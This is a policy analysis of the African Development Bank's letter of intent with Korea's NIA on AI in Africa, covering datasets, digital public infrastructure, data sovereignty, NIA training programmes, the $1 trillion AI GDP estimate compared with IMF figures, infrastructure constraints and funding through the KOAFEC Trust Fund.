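Consent would become more complicated if the team also recorded speakers in Benin. The team would have to follow two countries' laws and settle whether recordings could cross the border. The African Union's draft rules on data flows could make such cases easier.

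The Korean average of $1.2 million per dataset is a poor guide to the cost because it mixes all kinds of data and reflects Korean wages. The Yoruba team could also draw on African researchers, including the Masakhane network, who have been building language data for years and would probably be more useful than Korean experts for most of the right-hand column. NIA might contribute most in routine work such as file matching and stage-by-stage checks, since the Korean audit has shown the consequences of doing this work badly.

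### Digital public infrastructure

Digital public infrastructure starts with registers of people, businesses or land, laws on how those registers are used, and working networks. Public agencies, often with private companies, turn these into services that follow common technical rules, so a ministry launching a new benefit can connect to them instead of building its own.

An identity system lets people prove who they are, ideally without visiting an office. A payment system moves money between the government, banks and mobile money accounts. Data exchange lets one agency ask another a limited question, such as whether a child is enrolled in school, without copying the whole school register.

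Togo shows how these parts work together, and what happens when one is missing. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, its government launched Novissi, which made emergency cash payments to informal workers. People applied from a basic mobile phone. The system checked their voter card number against the electoral roll and sent the money to a mobile money account. The electoral roll served as the identity system, and phone companies already ran the payment system.

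Togo had no register that showed which households were poor. When it extended the programme to rural areas, researchers helped it estimate poverty by applying machine learning to satellite images and phone records. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, tested this method against survey data. It wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the geographic targeting options the government was considering, but 9 to 35 percent more than targeting based on a hypothetical complete social register.

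AI was a useful substitute for missing infrastructure, but a good register would probably have worked better. The method also did little for people without a phone or a voter card. These limits are an argument for funding registers and data exchange under the letter before more ambitious AI services.

#### Korea as a model

Korea ranks near the top of the World Bank's index of government technology and the OECD's 2023 index of digital government. Hwang presented Korea's approach at a World Bank summit and described a service that sends people notices about government services and answers their questions with AI. According to the WorldBank, Ko said that Korea built its national network first, then electronic government, and later moved on to data and AI, and that the whole process took about 30 years.

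The sequence is probably more useful to African governments than the AI assistant is. Korea has given residents a unique registration number since the 1960s, so an agency can usually tell that two records belong to the same person. A government in a country where many people have no official identity document would have to provide one before it could copy Korea's services. It is also hard to tell from Korea's high rankings which of its policies caused the success, and how much was due to wealth, good networks and a highly educated public.

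Korea's system has a serious weakness too. In September 2025, a battery caught fire while workers were moving it out of a server room at the government data centre in Daejeon. All 709 systems there stopped. Full recovery took 95 days, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026) by 국가인공지능전략위원회 (the National AI Strategy Committee). On 7 September 2026, two days before the letter's probable signing date, the state auditor blamed illegal subcontracting of the battery work and poor oversight, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026).

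A country that puts all its services on shared systems can lose them all at once. Backups in a second location reduce this risk but add costs, which is a problem for a government that chose shared systems partly to save money. NIA could give practical advice on this trade-off if it is willing to discuss the fire as openly as it discusses the rankings.

The Bank is already carrying out an Africa Accelerator for Digital Public Infrastructure with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), and the two organisations met in Abidjan in October 2026 to advance their joint work on AI, according to UNDP (2026). Staff from the Bank's ICT operations division took part, but Fall, who signed the NIA letter, runs industry and trade development. Unless the two departments coordinate, a ministry could receive separate advice from UNDP and NIA on the same identity system.

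### Who would control the data and systems

The main objection to partnerships of this kind is that an outside partner can gain lasting power over data or systems that a government needs. Once a foreign company has a copy of a dataset of Yoruba recordings, Nigeria cannot reliably get it back, and a model trained on them will keep its abilities even if the company deletes the files. Infrastructure can also make a government dependent on a supplier. If only one supplier understands the national identity system, it can raise its prices, and the government will find it hard to switch to another.

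These worries have some basis. Hogan Lovells' *Overview of data protection laws in Africa* reports that African governments already keep some sensitive material, including classified documents, on servers outside the continent. NIA also said in 2021 that it aimed to help Korean technology companies enter the African market, which is another reason for care. A more specific concern is that if NIA released an African dataset on its data portal under the terms of the August 2026 release, a student in Seoul could download it more easily than a student in Lagos.

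There is no evidence that NIA intends anything of the sort, and Korea is a less obvious source of political pressure than the United States or China. But a government shouldn't have to rely on its partner's good intentions. The usual reply to the objection is that a government can protect itself by insisting on local hosting, open standards and suitable licence terms. These all help, but each has limits.

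Local hosting keeps data on servers in the country, under the jurisdiction of its courts. This makes it harder for a foreign government to demand access, but a foreign contractor with an administrator's password can still copy the files. A small country may also struggle to keep a data centre running safely, as even Korea did. DataGuidance notes that the African Union framework favours specific localisation rules over broad ones. Keeping health and identity records in the country while storing encrypted backups elsewhere seems a sensible compromise. The location of government data will also matter in the "Data Embassy" project in Sierra Leone.

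**Open standards** let systems from different suppliers work together, which makes it possible to replace a supplier. DataGuidance describes two related recommendations in the framework, rights that make it easier to switch between cloud providers and standard contracts that protect public bodies' right to retrieve and delete data. A ministry can use a right to switch only if it has staff who can carry out the move. Before making the final payment, a government could test this by requiring the supplier to export all the government's data and having another team load it into a different system.

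**Licence terms** set out who may use a dataset and on what conditions. A government might let anyone in Africa use the Yoruba recordings freely but require foreign companies to pay or to share their improvements. Such terms are hard to enforce abroad, and they may deter developers who would have made a good Yoruba health service. A system like the Safe Zone, run from Nigeria, would give the government more control but slow researchers' work.

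Together, these measures can prevent most of the harm, but only if a government demands them before the work starts, while it can still choose its partners. That takes lawyers and engineers who understand the contract. The countries with the weakest regulators are therefore the most exposed, and they should get advice on data governance before they get a dataset or an identity system. Ideally, some of that advice would come from someone other than NIA, which would be a party to the deal.

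In its release, republished by allAfrica, the Bank named "the creation of AI-ready datasets" as a possible field of work but did not state who would own the datasets, where the partners would store them, whether NIA could put them on its own portal or whether Korean companies could use them. The letter itself may cover some of this, but more likely the Bank and NIA have left these questions to the agreement for each project, which would be normal at such an early stage.

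"Ownership" would be too vague a word for those agreements. In the Yoruba example, speakers would have rights over their recordings under data protection law, whoever paid for them. The transcribers or their employer might hold copyright in the transcripts, and a contract would set out who could keep copies, train models or sell the results. An agreement that only gave Nigeria "ownership" could still let a Korean partner do all three. Nigeria's negotiators would need to specify each of those permissions and what happens to the partner's copies when the project ends.

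## Training and technical assistance from Korea

The letter's fourth field is training and technical assistance to help public-sector managers and engineers use AI. In its release on allAfrica, the Bank named no course, venue or number of trainees. It also grouped managers with engineers, although they need different training. A manager at a tax office has to judge whether a supplier's chatbot is worth buying, while an engineer has to connect it to taxpayer records and notice when it gives wrong answers.

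NIA has published many figures on the people it has trained and the rooms it has equipped abroad, but very little on what changed afterwards.

### Courses for officials

NIA's standard course is a short visit to Korea, lasting five days in the sample timetable in NIA's *Global Academy*. Officials attend lectures on Korea's digital government plan, technical standards, cybersecurity and open data. They visit the National Information Resources Service, which runs the government's data centres, and companies such as Samsung SDS, LG CNS and Naver. On the third day they learn to write a concept paper, a short proposal for a project in their own country, and on the fifth they present it.

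The concept paper could be useful under the letter, since no project can start until a government wants one. But five days of lectures and visits will not teach an engineer to build an AI system. KAIST looks better suited to teaching that, and its own letter with the Bank also covers training.

Online teaching can reach more people at lower cost. NIA runs courses for the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Enrolment rose from 193 people in 2019 to 886 in 2020 after NIA moved the courses online, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIA Selected as ITU Global Excellence in ICT Education Institution*.

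The Bank's figure of "about 137 countries" for knowledge sharing most likely comes from NIA's *Korea ICT Leadership Program*, which has had participants from 137 countries since 1998. The programme holds forums and seminars for ministers and officials, mostly in Korea. Ministers from 13 African countries attended its forum in Seoul in June 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The International Community Must Strive to Reduce the Digital Divide*.

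The programme had 5,629 participants by the end of 2023, an average of about 41 per country over 26 years. "Sharing knowledge" with a country can therefore mean that a few of its officials attended a single seminar. NIA also gives larger country totals for other sets of courses, such as the 160 in lecture slides by its president, Hwang.

### Information Access Centres

An Information Access Centre is a suite of rooms, about 330 square metres, in a ministry, public institution or university. NIA's *Information Access Center (IAC)* describes a training room with computers and a digital whiteboard, a lounge where anyone can go online, a conference room with video equipment and a staff office. Newer centres can include an AI development room with workstations that contain graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most AI models. NIA can also supply a bus with laptops for rural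 areas.

NIA and the host country share the cost. Under NIA's 2024 call for applications, *Information Access Center Project*, NIA pays for the interior work and equipment. The host provides space in an existing building, runs the centre for at least four years, and pays for staff, maintenance, electricity and internet access. NIA gives advice once the centre is open. A centre with an AI room gets the same budget as a basic one, but NIA asks for an internet connection five times as fast.

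Governments apply for a centre through the Korean embassy, and the Korean government can take more than a year to choose a site. Applicants in August 2024 had to submit training plans that started in 2026. On a similar schedule, a government that applied in 2027 could open a centre in 2029, the last year of the letter's term.

By 2023 NIA had opened centres in 14 African countries: Algeria, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Madagascar, Malawi, Morocco, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Tunisia and Uganda. Egypt, Ghana and Rwanda appear twice on its list.

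Some centres have probably closed. NIA's list contains 69 openings in 51 countries and territories by 2023, but Ko reported 61 centres in 46 countries to the World Bank in 2025. Rebuilt centres that appear twice in the list could explain the difference in the number of centres, but not the five missing countries.

About 500,000 people a year use the centres, according to Digital Today's *NIA opens AI-focused information access center in Ethiopia*. That is roughly 8,200 per centre, or 33 each working day. This is a respectable number for a small computer facility, but it does not show how many people completed a programming course and how many came in to check email.

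The centre that NIA opened in Addis Ababa in January 2026 is the closest match to the letter's plans. It is in Ethiopia's Ministry of Innovation and Technology, has five GPU workstations and is meant partly to train central government officials. NIA also wants the centre to help Korean AI companies enter developing countries, and plans to supply Korean-made workstations with a Korean large language model. The ministry's staff should check how well that model handles Amharic before they build courses around it.

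Nigeria's new centre, at the Digital Bridge Institute in Abuja, has AI laboratories and mobile units. Osasómé and Timothy report in *Nigeria-Korea AI Centre Launched at DBI to Accelerate Digital Transformation* that it aims to train more than 50,000 young people a year. That would be six times the average number of users per centre, so the target looks very ambitious.

### Advice to governments

The Bank and NIA had worked together in Africa for a decade before their 2021 seminar. NIA's *Joint ICT Technical Assistance with IOs & MDB*, a list of projects from 2011 to 2023, includes eight assignments with the Bank in six African countries:

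- Mozambique: a survey of needs for an e-government plan (2011) and a strategy for expanding the government network (2018)
- Côte d'Ivoire: a survey of digital needs (2012) and a master plan for a government data centre (2017)
- Zambia: advice on policies and systems for residents' records (2013)
- Somalia: a workshop and advice on national digital policy (2014)
- Togo: an assessment of the country's use of digital technology (2015)
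- Malawi: assistance with digitising the postal service (2015)

The two institutions also held a joint conference in 2019, but the list includes no later work with the Bank, so the letter may revive an inactive partnership.

These assignments are also the best available test of NIA's advice. If Côte d'Ivoire built its data centre to the 2017 plan and ministries now use it, the advice was probably useful. NIA's list gives only titles and years, so it doesn't show whether this happened, but the Bank could ask its country offices.

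Other Korean programmes have firmer arrangements than the letter. In NIA's *IT Cooperation Project*, NIA and a partner country each contribute $1 million over three years, and a joint committee approves projects and reviews results every year. Between 2003 and 2019, NIA worked this way with ten countries on 122 projects. South Africa, the only African partner, took part from 2008 to 2010, and the work there included studying ICT education and developing multimedia teaching materials. A budget and a yearly review would make the letter much easier to judge, although many African governments would struggle to contribute $1 million.

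Korea also posts experts abroad to run Digital Government Cooperation Centres jointly with host governments. The experts give advice, run pilot projects and train civil servants. Someone who works in a ministry for months can see which systems its staff actually use, which a visiting lecturer cannot. One stated aim, however, is to expand the market for Korean suppliers, according to the Ministry of the Interior and Safety's *Current Status of International Cooperation in Digital Government*.

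Besides NIA, the Bank gets technical advice from the Korea Development Institute (KDI). The two have a joint project on digital tax administration in Liberia, which was on the programme of KDI's conference *Driving AI and Digital Transformation for Inclusive Growth* (2026), held two days before the letter's probable signing date. The project already has a specific ministry and system to work on.

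### NIA's offer with the World Bank

NIA has made a similar offer with a larger partner, the World Bank. It is a strategic partner in the World Bank's Korea Digital Development programme, which uses Korean experience to help low- and middle-income countries. The World Bank reported that the joint offer, which Hwang announced at its first Global Digital Summit in 2024, included expert training as well as AI training data and computing power.

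NIA has since delivered something close to this. Hwang's slides list AI development centres in Nigeria, Bhutan and Albania, each with workstations, training datasets and teaching facilities. The slides do not mention the World Bank, so NIA may have set up the centres through its own programme. The news list for the World Bank's *Korea Digital Development Program* includes study visits, forums and cybersecurity work, but no results from the joint offer. No public figures show how many datasets or how much computing time any country received. If the datasets came from the NIA data portal, users should check the labels first, given what Korea's auditors found there.

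In December 2025 the World Bank and Korea launched a larger initiative for such work, the Global Digital Knowledge Center in Korea. NIA is one of its partners. The World Bank (2025) said the centre would offer training, technical guidance and help with digital projects. *Scaling Digital Impact Through Global AI and Digital Knowledge Center* (Choi, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the centre was recruiting towards a target of eight staff, had invited proposals for innovation grants and was planning an AI Academy for October.

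The centre links its grants to World Bank lending, so a World Bank loan is the obvious way to fund the next stage of a successful pilot. The African Development Bank could do the same with its own loans. But both banks may ask for the same NIA experts, and the World Bank already has an office in Korea and a grant scheme.

### Evidence that the training works

Most of NIA's figures count outputs, such as people trained, centres opened and plans written. They show that NIA can organise courses and equip rooms in many countries, but they don't measure outcomes, such as whether officials use their new skills at work or whether clinics answer patients faster as a result. No independent evaluation of NIA's centres appears to be public, so the best evidence comes from comparable programmes run by the aid agency KOICA.

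The closest comparison is an external evaluation for KOICA of ICT training centres in Guatemala and in Iraq's Kurdistan region. The evaluator, KTE Corporation, used documents, interviews and surveys to compare the situation in 2011 with that in 2006, when the project started. Students and employers were satisfied, and graduates worked more efficiently and had better job prospects. But KTE could not say how far the project had met its goals, because nobody had set detailed targets at the start.

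The problems were mostly with staff. Several years after the project ended, most of the people whom Korean experts had trained had left their posts. Of nine Guatemalan trainees interviewed, six had moved to other occupations. The other three still worked at the centre, but two of them had switched from teaching to management. The turnover was bad for the centre, though some of those who left may have used their skills elsewhere.

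*Assessing the Effectiveness of KOICA Fellowship Programs in the Ghana Civil Service*, a 2021 master's thesis, surveyed 52 Ghanaian civil servants who had taken KOICA courses between 2006 and 2018, of whom 33 replied. It rated the courses very effective but found a related problem, that ministries did not place returning staff where they could use their training. The sample is small. People also tend to speak well of a course abroad, so the respondents' criticism of their employers is more informative than their praise for the courses.

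The most careful study, *Satisfying national and individual interests* (Kang, Kim and Kwak, 2024), surveyed 80 people from 36 countries who had taken KOICA master's scholarships and compared their careers and policy work before and after. The comparison controls for fixed differences between people and for changes that affect everyone in a given year. It found that the scholarships improved individual outcomes, such as promotion and pay, and national ones, such as policymaking.

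That is encouraging, but the method cannot rule out that people won scholarships just as their careers were taking off. A master's degree is also far more training than a five-day visit. The career effects were stronger for people from richer and better-governed countries, so they may be smaller in much of Africa. But the effect on the use of Korean policy examples was stronger for people from less developed countries.

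### Staff, equipment and local systems

Korean agencies have known about these weaknesses for a long time. KTE recommended that trainees pass on their knowledge to colleagues or stay in their jobs for a minimum period. It also suggested manuals and handover training for new staff. But trainees who stay may still not be given relevant work, as happened in Ghana. The Bank and NIA could ask each ministry to name the trainee's post and first task before the course begins. Training two people for each post would also help, at roughly twice the cost.

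Old equipment is harder to deal with. According to *Report on the 2nd General Meeting of Global IACNet* (Owusu, 2017), NIA had 50 centres in 2017 and was renovating two a year. At that rate, renovating them all would have taken 25 years. When NIA upgrades a centre, it pays for the new equipment, and the host must then operate the centre for another four years. This encourages hosts to look after the equipment, but the poorest may still be unable to pay for electricity and repairs. GPU workstations make this worse because they use a lot of power and quickly become outdated.

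Courses and software can also be poorly suited to local conditions. In Guatemala, the centre never used the e-learning software it received, partly because of language problems, and KTE recommended an open platform instead. NIA now agrees the content of its customised courses with partner governments. It should also have engineers work on their own ministry's records and software during their courses, with a Korean expert available for some months afterwards.

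Managers also need a reason to care about more than attendance. Owusu, who attended the 2017 meeting for the University of Ghana's centre, reported that NIA had no management guidelines for the centres until that October, 15 years after the first one opened. The judges of its "best centre" award relied on the centres' own reports and looked mainly at lectures and seminars. For training under the letter, the Bank could ask a year after each course how many trainees still work in the post they trained for and what they have changed there. With a few dozen trainees, one person could find out by telephone in a week.

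## Digital infrastructure and the estimate that AI could add $1 trillion

Trained officials can do little with AI without reliable power and a usable internet connection. In its release on the letter, the Bank left digital infrastructure as an option. It justified the partnership economically by saying that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's annual economic output, or gross domestic product (GDP), by 2035. That figure comes from the Bank's most optimistic scenario. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expect a much smaller gain, and even that depends on power supplies and networks that the partners do not promise in the letter.

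### The study behind the estimate

The $1 trillion estimate comes from the African Development Bank's June 2025 study, *Africa's AI Productivity Gain* (2025). The consulting firm Bazara Tech carried out the study under a G20 working group, according to the Bank's *Africa's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* (2025). The Bank released the study in December 2025 with a comment from Ousmane Fall, who said that Africa's challenge was now to act on time. Fall signed the NIA letter nine months later.

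Bazara Tech compared two versions of the year 2035. If Africa stays on its present path, its GDP reaches $4.23 trillion. If AI spreads widely, GDP reaches $5.23 trillion, and the difference is the $1 trillion. Five sectors provide 58 percent of the gain:

- agriculture: $200 billion
- wholesale and retail trade: $140 billion
- manufacturing: $90 billion
- finance: $80 billion
- health: $70 billion

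The firm appears to have derived its figure from a global estimate. AI could add more than $25 trillion to the world economy by 2035, according to African Leadership Magazine's *AI and Africa*, and in the best scenario Africa gets 4 percent of the gain. In a scenario called "status quo drift", pilot projects multiply but do not spread, and Africa gets 1 percent, or about $250 billion. If Africa would gain that much anyway, the investments that the Bank recommends would add about $750 billion a year rather than the full $1 trillion.

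The 4 percent share is the weakest part of the estimate. Africa's GDP is about $3.6 trillion in 2026, according to ATQ News, or 2.9 percent of the world total of $126.3 trillion in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). Bazara Tech therefore assumed that Africa would gain more from AI, relative to its size, than the rest of the world. Yet Africa scores 32 out of 100 on the firm's own AI readiness index, while the G20 countries score 68. One argument for the assumption is that cheap advice from a computer is worth more where doctors and agronomists are scarce, but people need access to a computer to get it.

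### What the $1 trillion means

The Bank worded the estimate differently in four releases about the September conference:

| Release | When | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| allAfrica on the NIA letter | "by 2035" | Digital infrastructure, affordable connectivity, reliable electricity, skills, enabling policies |
| allAfrica on the KAIST letter | "from 2035", with "nearly 4 percent in additional growth" | Computing power, data, skills, trust, funding |
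| allAfrica on the joint declaration | "from 2035 onwards" | Energy, connectivity, data centres, digital skills, trust frameworks |
| allAfrica on the Korea-Africa AI Hub | "by 2035" | Digital infrastructure, computing capacity, data, skills, governance, funding |

In the study's figures, the $1 trillion is the gap between two levels of GDP in a single year, 2035, rather than a total built up by then. The tax estimate is consistent with this. BusinessDay reported that governments could collect an extra $150 billion a year by 2035, which is 15 percent of $1 trillion. If the trillion were a ten-year total, the average gain would be $100 billion a year, less than the extra tax. If the yearly gain rose steadily from zero in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2035, the cumulative gain would be about $5.5 trillion.

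The $1 trillion estimate also does not deduct what governments and companies would spend on power lines, data centres and training to achieve it. As a measure of GDP, it includes profits that foreign owners of African data centres would send abroad.

"Nearly 4 percent in additional growth" is almost certainly a mistake. Four percent of Africa's present GDP is $144 billion, far less than the estimated $1 trillion, while four extra percentage points of growth every year for a decade would add about $2 trillion. Adding $1 trillion by 2035 would take roughly 2 extra percentage points every year for ten years. The study's 4 percent is Africa's share of the world's gains from AI, and someone at the Bank probably mistook it for growth.

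$1 trillion is about 28 percent of Africa's current GDP of $3.6 trillion. The Bank put it at "nearly one-third", which implies a GDP of slightly more than $3 trillion. The Financial Gazette's *Africa's biggest economies* (2026), also based on IMF data, gives an even lower figure of about $2.83 trillion for 2026. The difference from $3.6 trillion is too large to be a few months' growth, so it presumably reflects revised data, different exchange rates or a different set of countries.

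The study's baseline now looks too low. The African Development Bank forecasts growth of 4.2 percent for 2026 (*Africa's growth holds firm at 4.2 percent in 2026 amid global turbulence*). If an economy of $3.6 trillion grew at that rate until 2035, it would reach about $5.2 trillion, almost exactly the study's figure *with* AI. The Bank could therefore hit its 2035 target without any contribution from AI. Checking the estimate later will require evidence from firms, farms and public services as well as GDP figures.

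### Why the IMF's estimate is so much lower

The best independent estimate covers sub-Saharan Africa. Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Potential*, an IMF paper from July, worked from the bottom up, starting with the tasks that people do in each sector. Their formula for the gain in productivity over ten years is:

productivity gain = sum over all sectors of (sector weight × exposure × adoption × saving)

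The weight is the sector's output divided by GDP. Exposure is the share of tasks that AI can affect, adoption is the share of firms or workers that use it, and the saving is how much cheaper it makes those tasks. Suppose AI can help with half the tasks in a country's banks, a tenth of the banks use it, and it cuts the cost of those tasks by 30 percent. Productivity in banking then rises by 1.5 percent. If banking has a weight of 5 percent, productivity across the economy rises by less than 0.1 percent. To convert this productivity gain into a GDP gain, the team assumed that firms would also invest more, which roughly doubles the gain.

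With today's infrastructure and adoption, productivity in the region would rise by 0.2 percent over the decade and GDP by 0.4 percent. (*Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (IPS, 2026), by three of the team, gives the 0.2 percent as the effect on GDP, but in the paper it refers to productivity.) If adoption rose towards the levels of richer regions and AI spread to farming and other sectors, productivity would rise by 2.1 percent and GDP by 4.0 percent.

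Applying both sets of estimates to the study's baseline of $4.23 trillion makes them easier to compare, but the comparison is rough because the IMF's percentages leave out North Africa.

| Scenario | Gain in GDP | Yearly value by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, AI spreads widely | 24% | $1 trillion |
| Bank, status quo drift | 6% | $250 billion |
| IMF, high adoption | 4.0% | $170 billion |
| IMF, current conditions | 0.4% | $17 billion |

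Even the Bank's pessimistic scenario is higher than the IMF's optimistic one. Much of the gap comes from where each estimate starts. Bazara Tech started with a very large global gain and gave Africa a share of it, while the IMF team started with African jobs. About 77 percent of those jobs have little exposure to AI because they involve farming or other manual work, and fewer than 10 percent of people in the region use AI. The IMF team multiplied three small fractions together, so its estimate is very small.

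The IMF's estimate is probably too low. It leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, and its index of exposure to AI dates from 2021 and 2023, when AI systems could do far less office work than they can now. Schindler and colleagues note that the usual assumption of a 30 percent saving may be out of date, since newer studies found gains of almost 60 percent for programmers. But doubling the saving would only double the result to 0.8 percent of GDP, which is still small.

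Some economists expect much larger effects. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 56 advanced and emerging economies. With extra investment, that could produce a gain as large as the African Development Bank's estimate, but Africa would have to match economies with much better electricity and networks. But *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), another IMF paper, found that the effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries, and that better preparation would be unlikely to close the gap fully.

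The MIT Kuo Sharper Center for Prosperity and Entrepreneurship cites a higher estimate from GSMA, the mobile industry's association, of up to $2.9 trillion by 2030, or about 80 percent of Africa's present GDP. For planning, the IMF's 4 percent seems much safer than either the $1 trillion or the $2.9 trillion figure, though rapid progress in AI could make it too low.

### Electricity

About half of sub-Saharan Africa's people lack reliable power, according to Schindler and colleagues, and some 570 million have no electricity. About 35 million people gain access each year, but the population grows so fast that the number without power falls by only 5 million. At that pace, connecting everyone would take more than a century.

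Firms with a connection still lose power. In the region, 78 percent report routine outages, which cost them 8.4 percent of annual sales on average, compared with 5.2 percent worldwide. In Nigeria, 86 percent of firms own or share a generator. A clinic can buy one, but the fuel is expensive, and an AI service that works only while the generator runs may not save it any money.

Poor electricity supply affects people who want to run data centres much more than people who use AI. A farmer who asks a chatbot about maize needs a charged phone, and a small solar panel can charge it. Off-grid solar systems accounted for 55 percent of the region's new electricity connections between 2020 and 2022. But small solar systems cannot provide the large, steady supply that a data centre needs day and night, and a short outage can interrupt the training of a model.

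A data centre can also help get a power station built, because a customer that buys a lot of power for many years makes the station easier to finance. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 plan a $1 billion campus at Naivasha in Kenya that will run on geothermal energy. But if a data centre only draws on the existing grid, its neighbours may have more outages. Governments can prevent this by making new generating capacity a condition of the contract.

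### Affordable connectivity

In 2025, 36 percent of Africans used the internet, compared with 74 percent of people worldwide, according to International Telecommunication Union (ITU) figures reported in The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population*. ITU (2026) has since raised the world figure to 76 percent. In low-income countries, many of which are in Africa, 32 percent of people use the internet and 5G networks reach only 4 percent, according to the same ITU data, reported by 王 (2026) in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

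Cost is a bigger problem than coverage. Mobile networks reach 86 percent of sub-Saharan Africa's population, but many people within range still do not go online. In the most expensive countries, one gigabyte of mobile data cost more than 10 percent of average monthly income in 2023. Only about 55 percent of the region's mobile connections were on smartphones that year, compared with around 80 percent in East Asia and the Pacific.

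A written question to a chatbot uses very little data, while voice, photographs and video use much more. A speech service for people who cannot read could therefore be too expensive for those who need it most, unless it works over an ordinary phone call.

Text messages avoid much of the problem. Schindler and colleagues cite a study of an AI service that gave farmers advice by SMS. Over one season, its users had 16.6 percent higher crop yields and 23 percent higher farm income than a matched group of farmers. The farmers who signed up may have been more ambitious than their neighbours, and one season is short. Even so, the result suggests that people can get some of AI's benefits without broadband.

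### Computing power

Africa's lowest score in the African Development Bank study is 22 out of 100, for computing. Sub-Saharan Africa's data centres have about 0.4 gigawatts of capacity, less than 1 percent of the world total, and nearly half of the centres are in South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya. Most of the region's centres handle telecommunications and ordinary cloud services rather than training large AI models.

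Most users can rely on data centres abroad. A teacher in Malawi can use a model that runs in Europe if she can pay for it and has a connection. Local computing matters more when the law forbids a hospital from sending patient records abroad, or when researchers want to train a model in an African language. Only 5 percent of Africa's AI specialists have reliable access to the powerful computers that such research needs. A researcher may wait up to six days for the result of a training run, while one in a rich country can try a new version every 30 minutes. This delay helps explain why many of the best researchers leave.

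Companies have announced new capacity. The planned Kenyan campus would have 100 megawatts, a quarter of the region's current total. Cassava Technologies, an African company, and the chipmaker NVIDIA have a $700 million deal to install 12,000 GPUs in five countries. Some of this equipment may arrive late or not at all.

More computing would require more electricity. In one IMF scenario, sub-Saharan Africa has 0.5 percent of the world's AI data centre capacity by 2035, and those centres need 14 gigawatts, about a tenth of the region's generating capacity in 2023. The 14-gigawatt figure is probably too high, because it implies about 2,800 gigawatts of AI data centres worldwide, roughly twenty times the region's generating capacity. A much smaller expansion could still strain a weak national grid.

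### Finance and the remaining conditions

Data, skills and trust are the conditions closest to NIA's work. The Bank's study gives Africa 45 points for data, 29 for skills and 36 for trust, which covers laws and regulation. Africa scores 28 for finance. Venture capital investment in Africa fell to about $2.2 billion in 2024, and 84 percent of it went to Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Governments must also weigh spending on AI against their other needs. The Bank puts the continent's financing gap for the United Nations' development goals at $1.3 trillion a year, more than the $1 trillion it estimates AI could add.

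The study set early targets for December 2026, including a first $4 billion for an African AI fund and the start of construction on two regional computing centres, which it calls "Data Embassies". The one planned in Sierra Leone is in the conference's action plan for 2027 and 2028, so it looks likely to miss the deadline.

### How much the letter could add

The letter's firmest plans are for data, the area where Africa scores best. The Bank's summary of the letter includes no plan for computing, where Africa scores worst. The conference's declaration and action plan include modular data centres and computing credits for start-ups, but the Bank has not linked these to NIA.

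The money is also small. Korea had paid a total of $132.82 million into the KOAFEC Trust Fund by May 2026, about 13 percent of the cost of the Kenyan campus. NIA's five GPU workstations in Addis Ababa provide far less computing power than the 12,000 GPUs Cassava plans to install. NIA has no obvious role in electricity, and the Bank doesn't need the letter to lend for power projects, which it already does.

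NIA's most realistic contribution to infrastructure is planning, as in its earlier work in Côte d'Ivoire and Mozambique. Its engineers could prevent an expensive failure by persuading a ministry to share a data centre with its neighbours, or to pay for backup power before buying GPUs. They could also help ministries choose services that work by text message or on a basic phone, which would reach people years before a new data centre could. These benefits would be far too small to noticeably affect Africa's GDP.

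## How projects under the letter would be paid for

The Bank and NIA announced no money with their letter, so each project will need its own funding. The KOAFEC Trust Fund, the only source named in the Bank's release on allAfrica, could pay for a study or a training course, but it is too small to build much. A data centre or a national identity system would need a loan from the Bank, Korea, or both. As of early December 2026, neither the Bank nor NIA appears to have announced a grant or loan for any project under the letter.

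### The possible sources

| Source | Form | Best suited to | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| KOAFEC Trust Fund | Grants | Studies, advice, training | The Bank, with Korea's consent for larger grants |
| African Development Bank | Loans | Large systems and buildings | The Bank's board and the borrower |
| African Development Fund | Grants and cheap loans | The same in low-income countries, and policy advice | The Bank Group and the recipient |
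| Korea Eximbank, alongside the Bank | Loans, guarantees, equity | Large projects that both lenders want | Both lenders and the borrower |
| Economic Development Cooperation Fund (EDCF) | Cheap loans | Buildings and equipment | The Korean government and the borrower |

The last two overlap, because Korea Eximbank manages the EDCF, Korea's fund for lending to developing countries on easy terms.

A single project could use several of these sources. If a government wanted a national data exchange, a trust fund grant might pay for the feasibility study and a loan for the servers and software. Korea and the Bank planned this kind of combination for energy in 2021, when they set up a $600 million framework. Korean money would supplement the Bank's own financing and support project preparation through the KOAFEC Trust Fund, as Africa Energy Portal reported. The $600 million is the amount committed,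 and the amount that has reached projects may be much smaller.

The Bank could also pay for policy advice without Korean money. DevelopmentAid's *African Development Fund approves $3.48 million grant* describes a grant for work on industrial and trade policy in Cameroon, Chad, the Comoros, Madagascar and Togo. That is about $700,000 per country, which would be a reasonable budget for help with data governance. But low-income countries have many other uses for the Fund's grants, and a finance ministry may not make data rules a priority.

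### How the KOAFEC Trust Fund works

The Bank's board approved the fund on 15 October 2007, with $5 million from Korea to spend over five years, according to allAfrica's *AfDB Group Hosts New Korean Technical Cooperation Fund* (2007). The Bank's recent releases give both 2006 and 2007 as the fund's date, and this means 2007 is correct.

Korea adds money to the fund every few years. In Busan, it promised $28.6 million. Nairametrics reported that $4.6 million of this was due in 2023 and $24 million over the next two years. The fund had received $108 million by the end of 2022, so the full amount would have brought the total to about $136.6 million. The Bank put the total at $132.82 million on 31 May 2026, nearly $4 million less. A late instalment or a change in exchange rates could explain the gap.

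The board created the fund to support the KOAFEC action plan, so a proposal from NIA will probably do better if it fits the plan for 2027 and 2028. A consultative group of the Bank's executive directors reviews the plan, according to Devex's *Korea-Africa Economic Cooperation (KOAFEC)*. The directors represent the Bank's member countries, so African governments have some indirect influence over how the Bank uses the money.

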